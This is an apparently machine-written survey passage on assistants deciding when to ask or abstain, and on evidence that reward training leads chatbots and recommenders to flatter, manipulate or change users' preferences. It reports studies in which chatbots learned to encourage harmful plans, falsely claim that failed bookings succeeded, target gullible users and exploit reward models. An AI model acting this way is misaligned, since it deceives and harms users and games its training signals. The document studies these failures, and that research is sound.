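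Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expected that agents would need to ask the designer follow-up questions. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) presents REVOIR, a method for deciding when an assistant built on a language model should ask a question. The assistant writes down several guesses at what the user wants and weights them by how well they fit the conversation. It then simulates the user's answers to possible questions, estimates how well it could act after each answer, and subtracts a penalty for asking. It asks only if the result is higher than the value of acting at once.

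If all the assistant's guesses about what the user wants favour the same action, it has no reason to ask, however uncertain it is about the user's other preferences. On a test of household planning, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of users' preferences, while a model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44% and asked roughly five times as many questions. REVOIR also did about 6 points better than always asking. It often acted first when users could easily correct a mistake afterwards. Language models simulated the users, so the answers and the effort required of users may be less messy than in real use.

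Other methods have the agent abstain or hand over control. *Learning When Not to Learn* (Plaut, 2025) studies an agent that can abstain for a reward of 0 or act for a reward of at most 1, with no limit on the possible loss. An agent that always acts in the first round can have an infinite expected loss compared with the best policy. Plaut's agent is therefore cautious in unfamiliar situations, but Plaut assumes that abstaining is harmless. *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (2026) replaces inaction with a mentor's policy, which the agent follows whenever its own expected reward falls too low. This helps when doing nothing is dangerous, provided a competent mentor is available.

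An agent that never acts would pass any test that measures only caution, so *AgentAbstain* (2026) pairs tasks where an agent should refuse, ask or hold back with similar tasks where it should act. On one task that called for abstention, leading models behaved in four different ways, only one of which counted as a success.

Asking helps most when the user has a settled aim that the assistant doesn't know. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues assume such an aim, since their model fixes the user's intent before the conversation starts. But Alice's answer would depend on which evening the assistant asked her, and Stuck Taylor, who scores both careers equally, could only reply that either would do.

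## Do trained AI systems show these effects?

Most of the examples so far use invented people and numbers. Whether trained AI systems behave the same way depends on three separate claims:

- AI systems change what people want or how they judge things.
- The way developers combine rewards causes these changes.
- Every reward function involved would score the result below something else the system could have done.

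The evidence is strongest for influence, which researchers have tested in randomised trials with real people. Several experiments also show that training on ratings makes chatbots more flattering or manipulative, though few isolate the effect of how rewards are combined. None of these experiments tests whether the result is unacceptable under every reward function.

### Recommenders in a simulation

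*Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (Carroll, Dragan and colleagues, 2022) simulates a recommender whose users' preferences change. Each user's preference is a direction on a circle, and items closer to that direction engage the user more. All users' preferences start near 130 degrees. At each of ten steps, the recommender offers a selection of items and the user picks one. The user's preference then drifts towards one that is easier to satisfy with the selections they expect. Users choose more predictably when their preferences are near 80 or 270 degrees, so a recommender can get more engagement by moving their preferences there.

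One recommender used reinforcement learning to maximise the real-time objective, with engagement as the reward. A second was myopic, meaning it considered only the immediate reward. A third used reinforcement learning to maximise an equally weighted sum of three scores, based on the user's preference at each step, their initial preference, and the preference they would have developed with random recommendations.

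| Recommender | Score by the preference at each step | Score by the initial preference | Score by the preference under random recommendations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Myopic | 5.71 | 1.99 | 2.01 |
| Real-time objective | 7.49 | −0.08 | −1.09 |
| Sum of the three scores | 5.28 | 6.21 | 4.57 |

The real-time recommender drove users away from their starting point into one small region, and the myopic one did the same to a lesser degree. With the third objective, users stayed much closer to where they would have been otherwise. The users and learning method were the same in each case, so the objective caused the difference. But the researchers deliberately chose a setting that rewards manipulation, and they took the rule for how preferences change from an economic model. The simulation shows that a standard algorithm will find this kind of influence if it is available, but not how often it is available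 to real recommenders.

It also doesn't show that the real-time recommender is worse under every preference. The 7.49 and the 5.28 come from users whose preferences developed differently. A proper comparison would ask how users changed by the real-time recommender would score the third recommender's items. They would probably prefer the items the real-time recommender gave them, because those are closer to their new preferences.

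Real developers would have to estimate users' preferences from clicks. When the researchers did this with a learned model of the users, the estimates still ranked the third recommender above the real-time one, but understated the damage the real-time one did. Its estimated score by initial preferences was 1.28, when the true figure was −0.08.

### Chatbots trained on simulated ratings

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) moved from recommenders to chatbots in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They repeatedly trained a small language model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on conversations that users, played by other language models, had rated as especially good or bad.

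The chatbot started out almost entirely harmless but learned harmful behaviour within a few rounds of training. In one setting, users told a chatbot therapist that they wanted to do something destructive, such as taking drugs, and rated it highly if it supported them, so it learned to encourage them. In another, a booking tool failed without the user seeing the error, and the chatbot learned to claim the booking had gone through. When users asked about politics, it learned to agree with even their most extreme views.

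The fourth setting is the closest to the flattery example. Users were unsure whether to do something harmful for the first time, such as smoking. If they went ahead, they had a good experience and rated the rest of the conversation more highly. The chatbot learned to leave out the drawbacks, which made users much more likely to go ahead. It therefore got higher ratings by changing both what users did and how they rated it afterwards. Williams and colleagues concede that this setting is unrealistic.

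One experiment in the therapy setting varied the share of "gameable" users, who could be won over by harmful replies. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to recognise them from their background descriptions. It encouraged their harmful plans and gave everyone else appropriate advice. It could recognise these users even when the descriptions didn't mention that they were gullible.

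Two remedies had limited success. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little to stop the harmful therapy replies, even when it made up 75% of the training data. It did improve the chatbot's scores on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity, so a developer who relied on those tests would have underestimated the problem. The second remedy, using GPT-4o-mini to remove harmful conversations before training, often helped, but none of its four versions worked best in every setting. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the chatbot from lying about bookings, but the chatbot learned to talk users out of making them instead.

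These experiments show that training on ratings can cause manipulation, at least of simulated users. They are weaker evidence about adding up rewards over time, because the conversations had only one or two turns. Williams and colleagues also tried horizons of up to ten steps and found no significant increase in harm, but training was so unstable that this result is only weak evidence against the theory. In most settings, the users' standards also didn't change during the conversation. For example, the therapy users already wanted encouragement when it began.

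*Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties* (2026) trained a chatbot on whole conversations with simulated users. The reward was the average of a reward model's scores for each reply. The chatbot exploited the reward model, partly with the same tricks it had learned when trained on single replies, such as asking several questions in one message. A trick that works just as well in single-reply training probably exploits a flaw in the reward model, because that training has no later turns in which the chatbot could benefit from having changed the user.

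### Ratings as one reward among several

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April and began restoring the previous version the next day.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI first attributed the problem to focusing too much on short-term feedback. A few days later, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gave more detail. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the model's behaviour. The GPT‑4o update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened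 the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

An example with invented numbers shows how this could happen. Suppose the primary signal scores an honest correction 3 points above flattery, while users' ratings score flattery 2 points above the correction. With a weight of 0.7 on the primary signal and 0.3 on the ratings, the correction wins by 2.1 − 0.6 = 1.5 points. If the weights are swapped, flattery wins by 1.4 − 0.9 = 0.5 points. Keeping the weights fixed can't prevent this, because the signals disagree. If OpenAI's account is right, the rewards in this episode conflicted and training settled the conflict badly, which is a different failure from choosing something that all the rewards reject.

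The account is a diagnosis by people who knew the system well, and OpenAI called it an early assessment. It doesn't give the weights of the reward signals or compare versions trained with and without the new signal.

Before the release, OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and released the update anyway. Afterwards it said it would add such tests, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when user tests looked good, and introduce an optional trial phase. It also planned to give heavy weight to long-term user satisfaction. This should reduce flattery that users tire of, but a longer horizon can also reward slower forms of influence.

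Unlike the GPT-4o episode, a study at Meta included a controlled comparison. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained three versions of a chatbot on a mixture of rewards for helpfulness, safety and predicted "Love" reactions, heart emojis that users can add to a reply. The versions differed only in the weight on Love, with helpfulness always weighted 0.7 and safety 0.3. They then randomly assigned users to the versions, each of which answered at least a million prompts.

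| Weight on Love reactions | Change in Love reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Users often send a Love reaction (a heart) at the end of a conversation, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye, sometimes over and over. Both versions trained on Love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the first version, and their tone became more cheerful. Love reactions are rare, at about one per thousand replies, so a 28% increase adds only about 280 per million replies. The smaller increase is also imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from roughly 1% to 19%.

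Of these studies, this one gives the most direct evidence that the weight on user ratings affects a deployed system's behaviour. But it doesn't show that the users changed, because the chatbot may just have given more of the kinds of replies that people already reacted to with a heart.

Han and colleagues chose Love reactions partly because new users who gave more of them were more likely to return in their second week. They suggest training on retention itself in future, although they found that such long-term signals can be much harder to predict from individual replies.

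### Do people change over weeks of use?

The best evidence that AI can change what people want comes from *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025). The researchers adjusted a language model's internal activations to create five versions whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to talk with these versions for 5 to 10 minutes every weekday for four weeks. Another 1,506 people had only one conversation.

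On a 100-point scale, people rated the relationship-seeking versions 11 points more engaging than the relationship-avoiding ones in the first session, but 4 points more engaging by the twentieth. Yet after the month, people who had used the relationship-seeking versions were about 6 points more inclined to seek AI companionship in future. A single conversation had no detectable effect on this inclination a month later. About 23% of participants grew sadder about parting from the AI even as they liked it less. The relationship-seeking versions did not measurably improve emotional or social health.

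This is real preference change, but unlike flattery, it didn't raise later scores. Ratings of the relationship-seeking versions fell by 0.17 points per session, while ratings of the relationship-avoiding versions rose by 0.19, a pattern closer to the clickbait example.

A system that maximised the sum of these ratings over the month would still choose a relationship-seeking version, which averaged 7.4 points more per session. If the gap kept closing at the same rate, it would disappear after about 32 sessions, and after about 62 the relationship-avoiding versions would have the higher total since the first session. This extrapolates from only four weeks of data. Ratings of helpfulness hardly differed, so a system that maximised them would not clearly favour either type.

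The trial can't show that reward training causes such changes, because the researchers set the model's warmth directly.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used automated classifiers to search 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude for ones that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead them to act against their values. The most common severe risk, that of distorted beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk of any of these harms got a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average.

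In a few cases, the harm seems to have happened. Some users sent messages that Claude had drafted for them and soon regretted it, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". They had usually asked for the messages, so their earlier and later judgements conflict. Conversations of this kind got lower ratings than average. Other users adopted conspiracy theories that Claude had validated, and acted on them. Most of these users kept their new beliefs, and such conversations got higher ratings than average. The users who kept their beliefs resemble Bob, whose acquired reward function approves of the change.

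Sharma and colleagues don't know how the same users would have rated a different reply, and the people who leave ratings may not be typical users. Training rewards didn't fully reflect the bias in the ratings. When the researchers used a standard reward model to pick the best of up to 32 replies to prompts that invited harmful answers, the share of harmful replies barely changed.

Preferences also change for reasons unrelated to AI, so field studies need a comparison group. *HorizonBench* followed 160 people for 13 weeks and recorded how their preferences changed around planned life events. It also tested 25 leading models on simulated users whose preferences had changed. Every model chose the outdated preference more often than random errors would explain. An assistant that makes this mistake may not know which reward function currently applies, let alone plan how to change it.

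### Rival explanations

Other mechanisms could make a chatbot sycophantic without anyone's preferences changing. It may imitate flattering text from its original training data, learn from raters who mistake agreement for quality, or respond to personal details in the conversation.

Imitation can't easily explain why sycophancy increases when a model is trained on ratings. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trained two versions of one Llama model on people's ratings of chatbot replies. Two years after giving those ratings, 530 of the original participants compared the two versions with the original model and with a version that had personal information in its prompt, without knowing which was which. They preferred the versions trained on ratings, which were also more sycophantic and more relationship-seeking. The trained versions and the original model share the same early training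 data, so that data can't explain the difference between them.

Imitation could still explain some of the sycophancy that was present before training on user ratings. In the experiments by Williams and colleagues, the model often agreed with users' political views even before that training. Measuring how much of this agreement came from the text it was first trained on would require comparing models at earlier stages of training.

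*PRISM-X* also suggests caution about simulated users. When GPT-4o played the participants, it ranked the models in roughly the same order as they did, but it predicted individual judgements poorly and discussed different topics. This matters for the finding that chatbots can target the 2% of users who are gameable, because that finding depends on individual behaviour.

Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, looked for rater error in three large collections of human judgements. People preferred the more agreeable reply somewhat more often than the less agreeable one, by 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points in the three collections, though ties were the most common result. The gap was often largest where the user was right and agreement was appropriate, but when the user made a mistaken moral or interpersonal claim, it was 23.4 points in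 one collection and −2.3 in another. Raters don't always favour flattery, and how researchers choose and instruct them seems to matter.

People may also choose sycophancy without misjudging its quality. In an experiment reported in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging chatbot, and 54.6% said they would most like to keep talking to the sycophantic one. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the other participants to say that it gave the most useful advice. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concerns about ChatGPT's sycophancy in about 9.5% of the discussions it analysed, but some users credited ChatGPT's validation with improving their mental health.

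The learning algorithm could also be responsible. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (2026) points out that earlier studies often left it unclear whether the learned reward, the algorithm or the two together made models more sycophantic. Bhattacharjee and colleagues kept the algorithm fixed and changed the reward. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness and social harmony, they trained a small model twice, with an AI judge rewarding the value in one run and its opposite in the other.

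After 1,000 steps, the models trained to express the values agreed inappropriately with users in 39.9% of cases, compared with 36.9% for their counterparts. The difference was in the same direction for all 20 values and had grown steadily from 0.3 percentage points after ten steps. This shows that the choice of reward can cause sycophancy. But the effect is small, and the researchers had picked values likely to produce it. With 20 randomly chosen values, the direction of the effect varied.

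Adding a short profile of the user just before their message had a larger effect, without further training. It raised inappropriate agreement by an average of 7 points across 14 models, with increases ranging from 0.3 to 21.4 points. A profile of someone else made little difference. Part of the sycophancy in a chatbot with memory could therefore come from the information it stores about the user, even if its rewards and the user's preferences stay the same. In the GPT-4o episode, OpenAI also saw cases where memory made sycophancy worse, but had no evidence that it generally did.

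### Would every reward function reject the result?

A direct test would need two chatbots, one of which earns higher daily ratings. Researchers would randomly assign people to use one of them for several weeks, then ask both groups to judge a full record of what each chatbot did. People who had used neither would also judge the records, to stand in for the participants' initial preferences. The test would show the failure if all three groups preferred the chatbot with the lower daily ratings.

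The four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues comes closest to this design, but each participant judged only the version they had used. So we can't tell from its results whether people who had grown attached to a warm chatbot would have chosen the cold one after seeing both records.
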